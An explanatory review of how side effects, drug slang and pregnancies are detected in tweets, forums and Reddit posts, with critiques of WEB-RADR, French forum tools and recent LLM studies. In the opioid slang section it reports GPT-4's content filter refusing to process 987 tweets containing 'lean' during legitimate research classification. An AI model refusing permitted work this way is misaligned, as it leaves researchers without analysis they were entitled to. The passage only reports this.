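Some of the dataset's negative labels are probably wrong. In a quality check, a separate team reread 300 tweets labelled negative and found side effects in eight. Dietrich and colleagues corrected those eight, but if the 300 were typical of the roughly 32,000 tweets that people had read and labelled negative, several hundred more tweets that mention side effects are still labelled negative. A classifier that correctly flags one of them is scored as having made a false positive, which lowers its measured precision.

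### Losses at each stage

The table gives the recall of each stage for true drug–event pairs. The figure for the relation classifier covers only the pairs that reached it.

| Stage | Held-out tweets | Independent tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance filter | 95.3% | 64.4% |
| Drug name | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Medical event | 74.3% | 46.1% |
| First three together | 63.3% | 30.4% |
| Relation classifier | 80% | 63% |
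| Whole system | 52% | 20% |

The filter lost 4.7% of the true pairs on the held-out tweets and 35.6% on the independent ones. Only the drug recogniser did as well on the independent tweets, and it had an advantage because the project had taken its search terms from the dictionary the recogniser used.

Losses build up from stage to stage, and 30% of the pairs in the independent set got through the first three stages. If the losses were unrelated, the figure would have been 27% (0.644 × 0.896 × 0.461), which suggests that the same pairs tended to fail at more than one stage. One likely reason is that the filter deducts 0.2 from a tweet's score when it can't identify a symptom. An invented example is "ambien had me talking to the curtains again" (Ambien is a brand of zolpidem). This tweet contains no symptom word, so it could easily fail the filter, and if it got through, the event recogniser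 would probably not connect it with hallucination.

Because the components' success rates multiply, improving just one also has a limited effect on overall recall. With a perfect event recogniser and everything else unchanged, recall on the independent set would be only about 36% (0.644 × 0.896 × 0.63).

On the independent tweets, the system reported 777 pairs, of which 295 were correct, so its precision fell from 53% to 38%. Its F1 score halved, from 0.52 to 0.26.

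### Why the new tweets were harder

The drop in performance came mostly from the trained classifiers. The dictionaries alone, which look up phrases in a list, found 35% of the events in the held-out tweets and 33% in the independent ones. The 124 trained classifiers fell from 68% to 32%, so on new data they did no better than the dictionaries. The test on held-out tweets gave little indication of this because those tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets and followed the same labelling conventions.

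The drugs also differed. The six drugs in the independent set made up 5.6% of the drug mentions in Epidemico's side-effect pairs, where ibuprofen was the most common. People who take a stimulant for attention deficit disorder complain of different things from people who take a painkiller, and many are younger and write differently.

The annotators also used MedDRA differently. Epidemico's put words like "loopy" and "doped up" under Altered state of consciousness, while the WEB-RADR teams chose Euphoric mood or Feeling abnormal. Each such disagreement counts as two errors, a false positive for one term and a false negative for the other. Gattepaille and colleagues traced 77 of the 482 wrong pairs to these differences and thought another 52 could pass as correct. Accepting all 129 would raise precision to 55%, about what it was on the held-out tweets, though nobody reread the errors there as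 generously. Even if each of the 77 pairs also counted as a side effect found, recall would only rise from 20% to 26%, so the loss of recall is better established than the loss of precision.

The relevance filter's precision fell less than one might expect when side effects were rarer. The filter's developers had reported a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.92 on posts of which 25% described a side effect. On the independent tweets, of which 1.8% did, the filter had a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.63. If its specificity had stayed the same, its precision would have fallen to about 4%. Most of the new negatives must therefore have been easy to reject, such as adverts, news about drug prices, and tweets in which a search term like "intermezzo" had nothing to do with medicine.

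### Some side effects are much easier to find than others

The average F1 of 0.26 covers a wide range. These are seven of the ten most common terms in the independent set:

| MedDRA term | Pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 27 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 312 |
| Drug ineffective | 133 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 5,652 |
| Fatigue | 40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 2,715 |
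| Insomnia | 59 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 2,013 |
| Feeling abnormal | 74 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 231 |
| Adverse event | 57 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Social problem | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of training examples only partly explains this. Hallucination did best with only 312 examples, probably because people who hallucinate on a sleeping pill tend to use that word, whereas people describe feeling odd in many different ways. "Adverse event" scored zero largely because the WEB-RADR teams used it for vague complaints about "side effects", which Epidemico's annotators had labelled with another term. The teams mostly used "social problem" for tweets expressing dislike of a drug, such as "Talking about Drug X makes me sad", and Gattepaille and colleagues question whether such tweets describe medical events.

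Differences this large make a single alert threshold unreliable. If people reported fatigue and feeling abnormal 100 times each, the system would find 55 of the fatigue reports and 4 of the reports of feeling abnormal. With false positives added, it would show roughly 150 mentions of fatigue and 10 of feeling abnormal. An alert set to go off at 50 mentions would go off only for fatigue, although people reported both equally often.

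The filter's precision also depends on the drug. By Dietrich and colleagues' counts, 8.9% of the tweets about methylphenidate reported a side effect, compared with 0.15% of those about terbinafine. If the relevance filter had the same recall (63%) and specificity (98%) for both drugs, its precision would be about 75% for methylphenidate and 5% for terbinafine. For a company that made only terbinafine, an antifungal, nearly all the tweets the filter flagged would be false alarms, even if its average performance across drugs looked quite good.

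### Looking for signals

Finding side effects in posts was a means to signal detection, the statistical search for drugs and events that people report together more often than expected. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (event's share of all reports about the drug) / (event's share of all reports about other drugs)

If insomnia makes up 6% of the reports about one drug and 2% of the reports about all others, the ratio is 3. If the program misses the same fraction of reports for every drug, the ratio stays the same, but there are fewer reports to count, and a high ratio based on three or four reports may be due to chance. If false reports add four percentage points to both shares, the ratio drops to 10/6, or 1.7, and a real signal may go unnoticed. False reports concentrated on one drug can create a false signal. Gattepaille and colleagues found that their system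 sometimes labelled the reason for taking a drug as a side effect, and a system that makes this error will tend to link zolpidem, a sleeping pill, with insomnia.

Caster and colleagues tested signal detection on 75 drugs using two lists of known risks, one of 200 safety signals that experts had validated and one of 62 changes to US drug labels. They calculated the PRR, a related statistic and simple counts, both for the posts and for the reports that reached VigiBase in the same three years. They summarised the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true signal above a randomly chosen drug-event pair that isn't one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

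| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| AUC, label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals found early | 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Label changes found early | 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

"Early" here means before the date on which the risk officially became known, and the counts for posts are those of the best method. The posts performed at the level of chance. A method with an AUC near 0.5 raises alerts about harmless pairs as readily as about true ones, so it will be early on some true ones by luck, which could explain the 31 signals the posts gave early warning of. VigiBase did only moderately well, and it probably had an advantage, since drug-safety experts usually look for signals in official reports.

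### What the project recommended

Caster and colleagues concluded that broad signal detection in Twitter and Facebook, with the recognisers then available, "cannot be recommended at the expense of other pharmacovigilance [drug safety monitoring] activities". However, the project's final report lists skin discomfort, drug tolerance and elevated mood as "hot spots" where posts might help, perhaps because people mention such things to friends without thinking them worth a doctor's time. Gattepaille and colleagues likewise suggest narrower questions, such as whether a drug fails to work or people abuse it.

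Traditional drug-safety data contain little about women who take medicines while pregnant. The project also considered social media a potentially valuable source of information about them, according to *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024).

Companies and regulators had also worried that the law might come to treat every post like an official report, which could overwhelm the existing system. The project advised a risk-based approach instead. Its app attracted few reports in Europe compared with other channels, though WEB-RADR says these reports contributed to validated signals. In Burkina Faso and Zambia, reporting rose markedly after the app launched. Where official reports are scarce, asking patients directly may achieve more than classifying what they post.

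### Was the recogniser too basic?

Golder and colleagues argue that the signal study's conclusion is severely weakened because its recogniser mainly matched fixed phrases, an approach they call "extremely basic" even for the time. Gattepaille and colleagues, who worked on the project, call the same recogniser state of the art. It appears to have been a different system from their own, so the losses at each stage described above don't directly apply to it.

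Good evidence supports part of the objection. Dictionaries alone found only about a third of the events in either set of tweets, and the project's partners doubled the sensitivity of their MedDRA matching by adding wording from old VigiBase reports. If a program misses most of the events people describe, an AUC of 0.5 doesn't show that the posts are uninformative. Caster and colleagues partly accept this, naming the recogniser as one possible reason for their result.

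But more advanced methods did not do much better on the independent tweets. The trained classifiers of Gattepaille and colleagues found 32% of the events, and the dictionaries found 33%. Yu and Vydiswaran used a model that included BERT for the easier task of detecting whether a tweet reported any side effect. Their F1 fell from 0.63 on their validation tweets to 0.39 on the independent ones. On the same task, the system of Gattepaille and colleagues had scored 0.50 and the old relevance filter 0.46. The comparison is rough because only 34,369 of the 57,473 tweets could still be retrieved by 2022. Twitter's rules had prevented the project from publishing the text, so anyone who repeats the test has to download the tweets again and gets a smaller set.

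Golder and colleagues cite a system for drug reviews with an F1 of 0.944 as an example of what modern methods can do. Without a test on independent tweets, we can infer little from that score about how well the system would work on Twitter. The F1 of WEB-RADR's recogniser fell by half in such a test.

Golder and colleagues also report that 47 of the 60 studies they reviewed supported using social media in addition to traditional sources, and only five were unsupportive. These counts are weak evidence because the review did not assess the quality of the studies, and more than half of the studies looked at ten drugs or fewer. Only 13 tried to separate people's own experiences from other mentions, and six tried to exclude bots. Twenty-four studies found new or unexpected side effects on social media, but "new" sometimes meant absent from SIDER, a database of drug labels that has not been updated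 since 2015. Golder and colleagues point out that fewer side effects look new when compared with up-to-date sources.

Even a perfect recogniser can find only the side effects that people write about. In the independent set, 84% of the drug–event pairs fell into just four of MedDRA's broad classes, and more than half of the event terms occurred only once. Of about 2,200 tweets about sorafenib, 14 described a side effect. Many of the studies that Golder and colleagues reviewed found no serious events on social media. So the objection holds against the broad claim that posts can't reveal drug risks, but it gives no reason to think that a better recogniser would have raised the AUC to the level of VigiBase. To find out, someone would have to repeat the signal analysis with a modern LLM as the recogniser, because higher classification scores alone can't settle the question.

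### Patient forums in France

Tweets in WEB-RADR's sample had at most 140 characters, whereas people on patient forums can explain at length what they took and what happened. In *Use of Social Media for Pharmacovigilance Activities*, their account of the French project Vigi4Med, Audeh, Bellet and colleagues (2020) recall that researchers at first hoped such sources would reveal side effects that never reach the authorities. Vigi4Med collected 60 million posts from 22 French forums and searched them for side effects of six drugs, including the antidepressants agomelatine and duloxetine.

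Experts read 5,149 posts in which the Vigi4Med program had detected a side effect, and accepted 1,284 (25%) as valid cases. That is lower than the 38% precision of WEB-RADR's recogniser, though the standard for a valid case may well be stricter. Compared with patients in France's official database, forum users were younger, more often women, and had less severe side effects. The forums gave fewer signals but more side effects that were unexpected given the drug labels. Vigi4Med's researchers concluded that forums could complement official reports.

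*Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* (Kürzinger, Schück and colleagues, 2018) reports much better figures for three drugs, with an AUC of up to 0.85. However, its gold standard was the set of statistical signals in VigiBase rather than validated risks, so this AUC means that the forums agreed with VigiBase fairly well. In WEB-RADR's test against validated risks, VigiBase itself reached only 0.69. Kürzinger and colleagues also stress that up to 38% of the shared signals (12 of 32) appeared earlier in the forums. In the same comparison, 16 appeared later and four at the same time, and under other definitions of a signal, between 21% and 33% appeared earlier.

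Researchers on PHARES, a successor to Vigi4Med funded by the French medicines agency, built software that collects forum posts every day and displays possible signals on a dashboard. Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues (2024) evaluated it in *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* on 2,081,296 posts. It found at least one drug–event pair in 6% of them. On drug reviews by patients, its relation classifier had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.96. These scores and a sample of the output suggest that the software links drugs and events too readily. In one post that mentioned calcium and the thyroid drug Levothyrox, it found headache, cancerous nodules, tiredness and weight loss, and it attributed all four to both substances, recording eight pairs.

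Levothyrox was also the main case study. In 2017 the manufacturer replaced the lactose in the tablets with mannitol and citric acid. There was heavy media coverage, and French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year. PHARES detected a sharp rise in forum posts about the drug in August 2017, at the same time as the surge in official reports. It can evidently detect a sudden change in what patients discuss, but in this case it did so no earlier than the authorities' own data.

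The results for individual side effects are harder to trust. Karapetiantz and colleagues found a signal for tiredness throughout the period, including the months before the surge, so whatever set off the complaints in August can't have caused it. Tiredness is also a common symptom of hypothyroidism, or an underactive thyroid, which Levothyrox treats. The program listed hypothyroidism itself as the fourth most frequent "side effect". 82% of the Levothyrox mentions came from a single forum for people with thyroid disease, many of whom take the drug.

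## Side effects of weight-loss drugs read from Reddit by language models

LLMs process a whole post at once, so they should be better than the French forum software at distinguishing a side effect from the illness being treated. In *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) used two LLMs to analyse 410,198 Reddit posts from May 2019 to June 2025. Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite, and doctors prescribe them for type 2 diabetes and obesity. Their labels already list nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea, and the researchers wanted to know what else people complained of.

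### From posts to side effects

The posts came from nine forums, some about the drugs, such as r/Ozempic, and others about weight loss in general, such as r/loseit and r/keto. Each post had to contain a drug name from a search list. The list, printed in the supplement to *Self-reported side effects of semaglutide and tirzepatide in online communities* (2026), includes dozens of misspellings ("ozempick", "moonjaro") but not the common nicknames "sema" and "tirz", so the models were not given posts that used only these nicknames.

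GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, flagged 172,679 posts (42.1%) by 67,008 users as written by someone taking one of the drugs. GPT-4.1-mini then extracted side effects from those posts and matched them to MedDRA preferred terms. It found at least one side effect for 29,172 of the users (43.5%), with an average of 2.7 different terms each.

| Complaint | Users | Share of users with a side effect | Share of all users |
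|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 10,764 | 36.9% | 16.1% |
| Fatigue | 4,870 | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Menstrual and uterine bleeding disorders | 923 | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| – Bleeding between periods | 266 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| – Heavy periods | 261 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Chills | 332 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Feeling cold | 183 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Hot flushes | 151 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Sehgal and colleagues present the menstrual and temperature complaints as possible side effects that had not been recognised in trials or on labels. They suggest that the menstrual complaints could arise because the drugs probably act in part on the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control the menstrual cycle.

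### Three checks of 100 posts

The researchers compared the models' output with human judgements on 100 random posts for each task:

| Task | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the writer taking the drug? | – | 86% | 96% |
| Which drug? | 95% | 98% | – |
| Which side effects? | 87% | 97% | – |

These scores are good compared with those of the systems described so far, but Sehgal and colleagues don't state whether the people checking the posts had already seen the models' answers. Seeing them first would make agreement more likely.

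In four cases, the first model named a drug that the post didn't clearly identify, often because of the forum's name, such as assuming Ozempic for a post in r/Ozempic. The model's instructions encouraged this, since their first worked example gives "Mounjaro" as the correct answer for a post in r/Mounjaro that mentions only a "5mg shot". The guess will usually be right, but people stay in a forum after switching drugs. Such errors matter more for comparisons between the two drugs than for their combined totals, which hardly change.

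### How many posts really came from people taking the drug?

The first model's recall and specificity make it possible to correct the 42.1% with the earlier formula for estimating a base rate. This calculation uses the published figures but does not appear in the paper:

true rate = (0.421 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.381 / 0.82 ≈ 46%

On this estimate, about 190,600 posts came from people taking a drug. The model flagged about 163,900 of them and missed 26,700. It also wrongly flagged about 8,800 posts by other people, or 5% of everything it flagged. Precision is high because nearly half of all the posts came from people taking a drug.

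The estimate is uncertain because it is based on few posts. If about half of the 100 checked posts came from people taking a drug, the specificity of 96% is based on two errors in 50 posts. The 95% confidence interval for that specificity is about 87% to 99%, and at those limits the share of wrong flags would be 19% and 1%, respectively.

The 5% also doesn't apply directly to the 67,008 users. Someone who takes the drug may have one post flagged wrongly and another flagged correctly, and so belong in the total. At most, 13% of the users don't belong, which would require all 8,800 wrongly flagged posts to come from different people with no other flagged post. The real figure is probably lower, but nobody checked users, only posts.

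### Why the checks say little about rare complaints

The second model's precision of 87% is an average over all side effects, and it depends mostly on the common ones. Suppose a complaint appears in 1% of posts, which is a high estimate for chills or bleeding between periods. A random sample of 100 posts will contain one such post on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the sample contains one and the model labels it correctly, that is still almost no evidence that the model is reliable for that complaint, because a model that was wrong half the time would also label it correctly half the time.

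The published figures also show that overall precision could stay high even if every label for a rare term were wrong. The 29,172 users had an average of 2.7 terms each, or about 79,000 labels in total. If all 266 labels for bleeding between periods were wrong, overall precision would fall by only a third of a percentage point. If 13% of all labels are wrong, as the check suggests, that is about 10,000 labels, eleven times the number of users with a menstrual complaint. Those errors needn't fall on the menstrual terms, and "my period came twice this month" may well be easier for an LLM to classify than most complaints. But the validation can't confirm that, and precision can differ greatly between terms, as it did in WEB-RADR. Reading a sample of the posts that the model had labelled with a menstrual term would have been a much better test.

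*AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this work on a larger scale later that year. It started with 8.5 million posts from 16 forums and kept about a million of the longer ones. Two annotators labelled each test post independently, without seeing the system's decisions. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, extracted side effects with a precision of 88% and a recall of 78% (95% interval 70% to 86%). That recall is well below the 97% of the older GPT-4.1-mini. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at reading, since its instructions were stricter, leaving out symptoms that the writer only suspected came from the drug, and the annotators may also have been stricter.

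### What a perfect classifier couldn't settle

The count of 923 users does not show how common menstrual side effects are. Even if both models had made no mistakes, it would only be the number of people who took one of these drugs and wrote about such an effect in the collected posts.

Reddit posts are a self-selected sample. People with severe symptoms are more likely to post than people with none, and Sehgal told CP24, in *Thousands are sharing side effects of weight-loss drugs doctors may miss*, that Reddit attracts "both extremes". Side effects can also be underreported, because someone may not mention irregular periods in a forum about weight, or may not connect them with the drug.

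Another problem is that the right denominator is missing. Only people who menstruate can have irregular periods, and the study didn't establish how many of the 67,008 users did. The researchers point out that Reddit users are more often male than the general population, so the percentage among women would be higher. Most posts also omit how long the person has taken the drug. Even the 43.5% isn't a rate of side effects, because Reddit users mention what they like, while trial staff monitor every participant for side effects. The figure's similarity to trial results therefore means little, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn researchers are using AI and social media* (2026) describes it as in line with trials in which 40 to 70% of patients had stomach or bowel problems.

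Whether the drugs caused these symptoms is a separate question. Periods change for many reasons, and Sehgal and colleagues note that both weight gain and weight loss are linked to irregular cycles in women with obesity. Without a comparison group, they couldn't tell the effects of the drugs from those of losing weight. The general weight-loss forums might have provided a rough comparison, since many people there diet without medication. If those people reported chills and missed periods just as often, the drugs would be a less likely explanation.

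### Leads for trials, and headlines

Sehgal and colleagues accept most of this. They call their results hypothesis-generating and recommend that future trials use validated questionnaires to ask about menstrual changes and fatigue. In a press release from their university, *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects* (Penn Engineering, 2026), senior author Sharath Chandra Guntuku describes the symptoms as "leads that came from patients themselves". This defence is reasonable, because adding a few questions to a trial takes little extra work, so a lead can be worth following even if it is probably wrong.

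Guntuku also argues that finding nausea "shows that the method is picking up a real signal". That is true for nausea, which more than 10,000 users reported, but for the reasons given above, the nausea result is weak support for a complaint that a few hundred reported. The paper also goes a little beyond treating its findings as leads when it suggests that they may inform updates to patient counselling and drug labels. Changing a label would require stronger evidence than adding a question to a trial would.

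The press release quotes the first author, Neil Sehgal, as saying that nearly 4% of the Reddit users in the sample reported menstrual irregularities. That figure actually covers all reproductive complaints, and only among users who reported at least one side effect. The release gives the correct base further down. Among all users, 1.7% reported a reproductive complaint and 1.4% a menstrual one. Fox News' *Popular weight-loss medications linked to hidden side effects, study finds* and CP24 both give the 4% correctly but report that nearly 13% of "users" had psychiatric symptoms, which is also a share of those with side effects. Among all users, it is 5.6%.

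Most of the coverage included the researchers' warnings, but not in the headlines. Fox News waited until the end of its article to say that the findings were "signals, not conclusions". The Philadelphia Inquirer was more careful. It reported menstrual changes in "a very small number of people" and explained that the study had no placebo group.

### Later evidence on periods

No trial has yet settled whether these drugs cause menstrual changes, but other researchers have looked at official reports. Connor Frey and Mahyar Etminan analysed reports about female patients aged 12 to 55 in the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *GLP-1 RAs linked to broad menstrual adverse event signals in reproductive-aged patients* (2026). They used the reporting odds ratio, which, like the PRR, is above 1 when reports about a drug mention an event unusually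 often. For semaglutide, the ratio was 3.5 for heavy periods and 2.9 for bleeding between periods. For tirzepatide, it was 1.6 for bleeding between periods, and there was no signal for heavy periods. Neither drug had a signal for irregular periods, which 211 Reddit users had reported.

This partly supports the Reddit findings. But the two sources aren't fully independent, because publicity about a side effect prompts people to report it. Frey and Etminan list this among their limitations, and they also couldn't rule out obesity itself as the cause.

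Makkena (2026), in *Comparative Gynecological Safety of the Dual GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Tirzepatide*, used the same database to compare tirzepatide directly with semaglutide. Gynaecological bleeding made up 0.60% of reports from female patients for tirzepatide and 0.62% for semaglutide. A comparison between the two drugs can't detect an effect they share, so these figures don't show that either is harmless. Makkena also points out that some of the bleeding may be normal periods returning. Many women who take these drugs have polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that can stop ovulation, and losing weight can restart their periods.

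Other work also suggests that some menstrual changes may be improvements. *Evidence That Semaglutide Represents an Important Tool for Treatment of Irregular Menses* presents the drug as a possible treatment for the problem that Reddit users complained of. In *Do GLP-1 weight loss drugs affect the menstrual cycle?*, a survey by Natural Cycles, which sells a fertility-tracking app, 27% of respondents had noticed a change in their cycle, and more predictable periods were among the most common changes. A MedDRA term such as "Menstrual disorder" doesn't record whether a cycle was regular before the drug, so a count of such terms could include both harm and recovery.

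A return of ordinary periods can't explain every case of bleeding. *Postmenopausal bleeding associated with semaglutide* describes a 58-year-old woman who began bleeding six weeks after starting the drug. Her doctors ruled out cancer and other common causes, and the bleeding ended within five weeks of stopping the drug. One patient can't show how often this happens, but the timing and the medical tests are better evidence of cause than most Reddit posts provide.

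### Feeling cold, and feeling hungry

Temperature complaints have had less attention. Xue and colleagues found "feeling cold" in 1.6% of tirzepatide posts that reported a side effect and 0.5% of semaglutide posts. The gap appeared every year from 2022 to 2026. It also appeared both in posts that named the drug and in posts where the researchers inferred it from the forum, which they did for 43.1% of the side effects. Random classification errors would not produce such a consistent gap. But the drug itself may not be the cause, because people on tirzepatide tend to lose more weight, and weight loss can make people feel cold. In the same posts, nausea was less common with tirzepatide than with semaglutide (29% against 38%), whereas trials that compared the drugs directly found similar rates.

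The choice of what to count as a side effect can matter as much as the choice of model. Sehgal and colleagues counted decreased appetite as a side effect for 3,371 users, although the drugs work by reducing appetite. Xue and colleagues counted it only when the user presented it as a problem.

The difference is larger for retatrutide, an unapproved drug that people buy online from sellers who label it "for research". The Pennsylvania group's *Self-Reported Side Effects Among Reddit Users Taking Unapproved Retatrutide* (2026) found 7,823 current users with at least one symptom. *Побочные эффекты ретатрутида в Reddit не совпали с результатами испытаний* (Лищук, 2026) reports that the most common symptom was increased appetite, at 17.1%, ahead of fatigue and increased energy. In trials, patients lost a lot of weight, and the most common side effects were nausea and other digestive problems.

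Xue and colleagues don't count returning hunger as a side effect, so the most common finding would disappear under their rules. Many of these posts may only mean that the drug wasn't working, perhaps because the dose was too low or the vial contained something else. The researchers themselves mention that products and doses vary and that some users take several such substances at once. An LLM can identify posts in which people say they take retatrutide, but it can't determine from those posts what they injected.

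### Slang that word lists miss

Searching by drug name works especially badly for opioids because people often use ambiguous slang to avoid moderators. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, and "fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets with such slang in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*.

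In the first test, the models had to decide whether an ambiguous word referred to an opioid. Only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing "smack" used it that way. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets, of which 25 were correct and five had been marked "unsure" by the human annotator. Its recall was 89%, and its specificity of 99.9% was high enough to keep precision at 83% even though only 0.5% of the tweets referred to an opioid. Gemini found 27 of the 28 but also flagged 45 other tweets.

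The second test used no search word. The four models read tweets from users in New York and California, and the researchers compared their results with those of six published word lists. The models found 69% to 97% of the opioid tweets, while the lists found 5% to 39%. GPT-5 had the highest precision of the models at 0.79, but four of the lists were more precise, scoring between 0.84 and 1.00. Carpenter and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile for a first filter before manual review.

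The gain in recall is probably real but overstated. The annotator labelled every tweet that GPT-4 flagged or couldn't confidently classify, but only 1,500 of those it rejected, leaving more than 260,000 unlabelled. If those 1,500 contained even one opioid tweet, the unlabelled tweets could contain a hundred or more, compared with 114 in the whole labelled set. The selection also favours the LLMs over the lists, because a tweet that a list caught and GPT-4 missed was unlikely to be labelled. The "smack" test doesn't have this flaw, because the annotator read every tweet.

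For the third test, the researchers replaced slang words with the names of Pokémon to imitate slang that was new to the models. Average recall was 59%, with a precision of 98%. The models missed about four in ten of these tweets, but a handful of correct ones can be enough for researchers to notice a new word and search for it.

Content filters caused fewer problems than expected. GPT-4 refused to process 987 of the tweets containing "lean", a slang name for a drink made with codeine. Carpenter and colleagues counted these refusals as "not opioid-related", which was wrong for only three tweets, because the filter mostly reacted to violent or sexual language. This rule would be much riskier for a topic that the filters are designed to block, because a refusal could then mean that the post belongs in the category.

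A tweet about opioids need not come from someone who uses them; one that was correctly classified as opioid-related is a statement about keeping fentanyl off the streets. On the 100 tweets used to refine the instructions, GPT-4 identified opioid tweets without error, but its specificity fell to 84% when it had to find tweets about direct use. Carpenter and colleagues support monitoring only of populations and "strongly oppose" using LLMs to profile, censor or criminalise individuals. They argue that no method can reliably tell from people's posts whether they use opioids, since anything written online may be untrue. They release the tweets only on request, partly because the people who wrote them never agreed to be in a dataset about opioids.

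## Finding pregnant users on Twitter to study drug safety

Many women announce their pregnancies to everyone they know. In the 2010s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began collecting these announcements from Twitter to study which drugs are safe in pregnancy. WEB-RADR researchers also thought social media might help with this subject.

Doctors have little evidence on the safety of drugs during pregnancy. *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* (Falci, 2026) reports that only 4% of clinical trials in the past decade allowed pregnant women to take part. Fewer than one in five labels for new US drugs included human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding. Yet 79% of women in a survey Falci cites took at least one medication while pregnant.

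The usual substitute for a trial is a pregnancy registry, which enrols women who have taken a drug and follows them until the birth or longer. Registries reach only a small fraction of these women, and many who enrol drop out, as Sarker, Chandrashekar and colleagues explain in *Discovering Cohorts of Pregnant Women From Social Media for Safety Surveillance* (2017). Golder, Chiuve and colleagues write in *Pharmacoepidemiologic Evaluation of Birth Defects from Health-Related Postings in Social Media* (2018) that a registry is large enough to detect a drug that causes defects in a quarter of babies, but too small to detect one with a moderate effect.

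### From announcements to timelines

Sarker and colleagues searched Twitter's live feed for five words, including "pregnant" and "baby". They kept the tweets that matched one of 14 patterns, such as "I'm … weeks pregnant", "my pregnancy" and "baby coming soon". This produced more than 200,000 tweets in 18 months.

Three annotators labelled 14,156 of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.79 on the 1,000 that all three read. About 69% of the labelled tweets came from women writing about their own pregnancy. The researchers then trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that learns which words and phrases separate two classes.

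For real announcements, the classifier had a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.88. For false ones, its F1 was only 0.68. Nearly four in ten of the tweets it rejected were real announcements, because the researchers had tuned it for precision. That choice suits the purpose, because there were plenty of pregnant women to find and including users who weren't pregnant would distort a study. Accepting every tweet that fitted a pattern would have given a precision of about 0.70, so the classifier cut the share of wrong entries from about 30% to 7%. It still accepted 15% to 24% of the false announcements, depending on which published figures one uses.

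The program ended up with 71,954 users. It downloaded each user's available past tweets and checked for new ones every week, collecting over 250 million in total. If the precision of 0.93 held for users as well as tweets, about 5,000 of these people were not pregnant.

Collecting old tweets has an advantage over a registry. In one timeline, the program identified a woman when she was 25 weeks pregnant, and her earlier tweets mentioned taking the painkiller tramadol after a tonsil operation in the first trimester. A registry that enrolled her at 25 weeks would have had to rely on her memory of taking the drug.

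### Jokes, siblings and puppies

Many false pregnancy announcements are jokes. One person tweets "I've been pregnant for 2 years now" with hashtags about obesity and wine. Others are about someone else's baby, as in "Cant believe im having a baby brother!", which begins much like a real announcement. In tweets with "baby coming soon", "baby" often meant a boyfriend or girlfriend. Tweets about an addition to "our family" sometimes referred to a new pet or a marriage.

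Some of these mistakes harm a study more than others. Someone joking about their weight will probably never mention a due date, so a later step is likely to exclude them. An expectant father may well mention one, so the study could count his painkillers as drugs taken in pregnancy. Sarker and colleagues suggested adding a program to detect the writer's gender and dropping the patterns that caused the most errors.

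A tweet that the classifier labels correctly may still refer to a past pregnancy, which can make the user useless for research. "My pregnancy" was the most productive of the 14 patterns, but women also use the phrase when writing about school-age children. By the 2018 study, the database held 112,429 users, but Golder and colleagues estimated that only 44,825 of the timelines (40%) included tweets posted during the pregnancy.

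### A label with an end date

To tell whether a woman took a drug while pregnant, researchers need to know when her pregnancy began and ended. A database label that marks her as pregnant is not enough, because pregnancy lasts about nine months and the label stays until someone removes it.

The first attempt, in 2017, looked for a number and a word like "weeks" close to "pregnant". It found a match in 44% of 34,895 timelines, but it assigned the right trimester only about half the time in a small sample that the researchers checked.

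*Pregex* (Klein, Kunatharaju and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with more than 100 handwritten search patterns and some arithmetic. If someone tweets in July 2020 that she is due on 8 February, the program subtracts 40 weeks and puts the start of the pregnancy at 4 May 2020. If she tweets that she is 21 weeks pregnant, it subtracts 21 weeks from the date of the tweet to get the start, then adds 40 weeks to get the due date. Annotators checked 4,017 matching tweets, and 96% reported an ongoing pregnancy. The program calculated the right dates for 99% of those. Of the 142 tweets matched in error, 42 were about other things that fall due, such as payments.

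These are excellent scores, but they apply only to tweets that fit a pattern. The researchers ran the program on more than 550,000 users and found matching tweets from just over 100,000. They did not measure how many datable pregnancies the program missed among the other users.

The program also uses the due date as the end of the pregnancy. One woman in the group's study of heart drugs tweeted that her baby was due in 100 days, so the program set the end of her pregnancy at 4 May 2020. Her baby arrived on 2 April. The program would have counted any drug she started in the 32 days between those dates as taken during pregnancy.

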